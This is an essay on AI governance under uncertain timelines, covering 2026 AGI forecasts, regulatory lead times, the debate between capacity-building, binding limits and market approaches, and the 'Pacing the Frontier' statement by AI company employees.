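The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that can outperform a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

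The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects a decisive change much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish of these forecasters gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

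Other forecasts fall in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress cite a simple model from METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

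A METR report of 5 November prompted many of the latest changes. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

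Forecasts have also changed direction within a single year. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress was about two thirds as fast as it had expected, and moved its forecast for AGI later, to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April, Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). FutureSearch, which tracks named forecasters, found that nearly all of them moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

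When recent forecasts of AI progress have been wrong, they have usually been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the expert survey, for example, the panels expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of between three and four hours with 80 percent success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

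A median of 2050 therefore looks too late, especially since the experts gave it before most of the year's events. But a group that moved its dates by years between February and November could move them again, and success on software tasks may not carry over to all other work. It would be unwise to rule out 2027 or to plan only for that year.

### The chance of being ready

With an uncertain arrival date, there is no single latest start. Governments can only make it more likely that the rule will be working in time:

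chance of being ready = chance that transformative AI arrives later than (start + lead time)

To put numbers on this, suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each year, provided it has not arrived already. If a forecaster gives an even chance that it arrives within m years, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is

(1/2)<sup>t/m</sup>

We adjust the expert survey by multiplying an 80 percent chance of AGI this century by a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039 if it comes at all, which gives a 20 percent chance by the end of 2039. That is 13 years from January 2027, so the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years is 0.8<sup>t/13</sup>.

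| Forecast | Parallel work from January 2027 | Parallel work from January 2029 | Work in series from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance by the end of 2028 | 11% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Even chance by the end of 2032 | 47% | 37% | 15% |
| Expert survey: 20% by the end of 2039 | 89% | 86% | 75% |

The forecast in the first row is a little slower than the AI Futures Project's, and the one in the second is near the date in METR's simple model. Waiting two years lowers the chance by 5 percentage points in the first row, 10 in the second and 3 in the third. On the shortest forecast, the chance was already small, and the delay halves it. Doing one thing at a time is worse than a two-year delay on all three forecasts, so a government that works this way will lose more than it gained by starting promptly.

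The first row also supports quick measures. If work starts in January 2027, a full treaty would probably come too late, but a measure that takes one year to build would have a 71 percent chance of being ready in time. People who believe the short forecasts therefore have good reason to work first on incident reporting, crude inspections and plans for an interim agreement.

These sums are rough because they treat the yearly chance as constant and use AGI as a stand-in for transformative AI. A rule on training would also have to work before the decisive training run, which might happen months before AGI arrives. The forecasts also assume that governments do nothing to change the arrival date. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten extra years would be enough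 for the parallel path but not for work in series. But the two governments would first have to agree to slow down, which would also take time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People who want to wait for better evidence face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

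AI governance has examples of both halves of the dilemma. The European Commission acted early, but its 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The longer governments wait to put checking equipment into AI chips, the more chips without it will already be in use. Long lead times make the dilemma worse, because a government that waits for clear evidence of harm then has to wait for the critical path as well. If the work ran in parallel, the government would have to recognise the danger 6.5 years in advance.

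Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and do little harm if they turn out to be wrong. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, is the most developed version of that advice for transformative AI.

### Build the capacity, postpone the heavy rules

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. Transformative AI may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to reduce them. Its military importance will make some government oversight inevitable. And governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

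The essay doesn't defend the first assumption, but the forecasts above make it hard to dismiss. The record of inspectorates and standards bodies supports the last assumption. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build institutions, information channels and flexible legal powers now, and put off heavy rules until they know more. Developers would report on their models and allow independent audits. Employees could report dangers without losing their jobs. Governments would hire experts, test models and help companies protect those models from theft.

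Most of this would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock calculate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. But they argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. That reasoning supports funding a testing institute, but it would also justify a great deal of waste. Money isn't the only constraint, since Winter and Bullock also describe how the American government and the EU struggle to hire experts who can earn far more in industry.

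One example of premature law is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress was worried about people copying music at home on digital recorders, so it made manufacturers limit the copies their machines could make. People soon began copying music on personal computers, which the Act didn't cover, and the law was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. A more recent example is California's SB 1047, which set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

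Both laws fixed a definition that the technology outgrew, which supports letting a regulator update definitions more than it supports having no law. Winter and Bullock themselves credit the Montreal Protocol, whose parties could tighten its limits later, with reversing the damage to the ozone layer.

*Radical Optionality* deliberately leaves out emergency authority, a power that a crisis might require. Such authority would let a president stop a dangerous project quickly, but a president could also use it against political enemies. In the paper's view, the American government was already misusing such powers in its contract dispute with Anthropic. The plans for a quick deal in a crisis rely heavily on executive power, so a government that followed the paper exactly would still have to decide who could order an emergency halt.

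### The case for binding limits now

Supporters of immediate limits can accept all four assumptions and still reject the conclusion. If AI automates its own development in 2027, governments may lose the option to regulate later. More than 50,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute letter that asks for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. Christiano wants a pause until alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) and security have improved greatly.

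Winter and Bullock reply that limiting research in democracies might not reduce the overall danger, since authoritarian states would continue it. They also doubt that the possible harm outweighs the possible benefit, because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They think a treaty banning advanced development has no realistic chance of adoption soon, and they argue that anyone who wants one should still support capacity-building in the meantime.

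The first reply is weaker against a treaty that includes China, which many supporters of limits want. The political reply has held up so far. States also can't yet verify a selective limit, only something close to a complete halt. If the expert survey is right, a strict limit adopted in 2027 could prevent decades of medical and economic progress.

A rule could be binding now and take effect later. Winter and Bullock favour "if-then commitments", which apply only after a specified event, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability. Legislatures could pass such a rule before the danger was certain, and developers would lose little if the danger never came. Supporters of a ban would still object that a company might build a model with that ability in its own laboratory before anyone ran the test.

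### The case for leaving it to the market

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer argue for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and otherwise leave companies to agree on standards. They can point to nuclear power, where Winter and Bullock accept that excessive regulation probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths because people kept breathing polluted air from other fuels. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear control of AI by a small group of gatekeepers more than widespread access to it.

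Winter and Bullock answer that almost nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market, and that transformative AI could matter as much to armies. Companies might write better standards than officials, but they couldn't force rivals to follow them. Even a system of competing private regulators would need a capable public office to license them. An unprepared government may also overreact. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 is the sort of improvisation Winter and Bullock had warned about two months earlier.

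Sceptics of government also fear that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock's main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, which won't reassure someone who distrusts those politicians. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that there is no guarantee against abuse. A reader replied that expert staff would be harder to keep because the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that has usually regulated technology companies.

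This objection is stronger against licensing and emergency powers than against testing and reporting, because information about a dangerous model is useful even to someone who wants the smallest possible response.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

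Reuters counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, and a week later there were more than 1,300. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind. That was about 4 percent of the three companies' combined staff, but it included some of their most senior people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

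The request was moderate, which made it easier to sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they wanted only the possibility of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said a change of pace might become necessary and would need preparation.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft. He compared it to an announcement that a bridge could greatly improve commuting, made by engineers who disagree about whether the bridge will collapse. The phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, and Soares suspects that readers and signatories understood it differently. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He still called the statement progress. Mowshowitz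 agrees with much of this but thinks many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

Fist and Khan have the opposite worry, that people may agree to "pacing" before anyone has defined it. They find three claims in the statement: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow it down is a good remedy. They find real support for the first claim, though they think it is unclear how much automation will speed up progress, and they consider the dangers plausible. They think whether slowing down would help depends on how governments do it. They would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

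The companies' sincerity is also easy to doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's hacking incidents, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that both were said to be working on more powerful models. Companies that want a collective slowdown but can't risk going first would act this way, but so would companies that only want to look responsible.

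Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September, the sponsors of leading state AI safety laws went further and asked developers to immediately set up a verifiable way of pacing themselves, because government moves more slowly than AI (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Neither endorsement provides the tools the employees asked for.

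### Which tasks can wait?

Fist and colleagues offer five criteria for choosing what to do under uncertainty. A measure should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

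Lead time is a further reason to begin early. Governments can postpone a task until AI reaches some warning level only if they can finish the task before AI reaches the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every d months and the task takes L months, the warning level can be no higher than

dangerous level / 2<sup>L/d</sup>

Fist and Khan report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a seven-month job, such as the final training of inspectors, could wait until AI reached half the task length at which it would become dangerous. A five-year job would have to start at about 1/380 of that length. If AI became dangerous when it could do a month of skilled work, roughly 167 hours, the five-year job would have to start when AI could complete 26-minute tasks. In April 2026, AI could already complete tasks of an hour and a half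 with 80 percent success. Governments therefore can't wait for a warning sign before they start on new chip features or a trusted verification system.

| Task | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing staff | Now | Hiring is slow, and today's models need testing anyway |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Now | Cheap, and later decisions depend on the information |
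| Verification research and joint trials with China | Now | Takes years, and the same methods serve many rules |
| Register of AI chips | Now | The untracked stock keeps growing |
| Draft treaty text and inspection procedures | Now | Cheap to write and easy to revise |
| Plan for an interim agreement | Now, and first in line on short forecasts | Could be ready within months |
| Refitting existing chips | When governments have chosen a method and expect to use it | Expensive, and an early design may be wrong |
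| Full inspectorate | When the treaty is close to entry into force | Idle inspectors cost money and forget their training |
| Binding limit on training runs | Pass the law early, apply it at an agreed threshold | Costly if the danger is far off |
| Complete halt | When there is strong evidence of imminent danger | Costliest of all, and hard to sustain |

The tasks to start now cost little by government standards. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, to receive at least $84 million a year and increase its staff to 184. Even if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050, governments could use the testers to find security flaws and the chip register to catch smugglers.

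Some measures on their list are riskier to start under some forecasts than others. They also recommend tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, which they think could help extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead might allow more time for safety work and give American negotiators more leverage. But the controls might also convince China that talk of pacing is a way to keep it behind, and American companies could use the extra time to build more powerful models. The lead could be valuable if transformative AI is a year or two away. If it is twenty years away, China has time to build its own supply of chips, and the United States may have made a treaty harder to negotiate in exchange for a temporary advantage.
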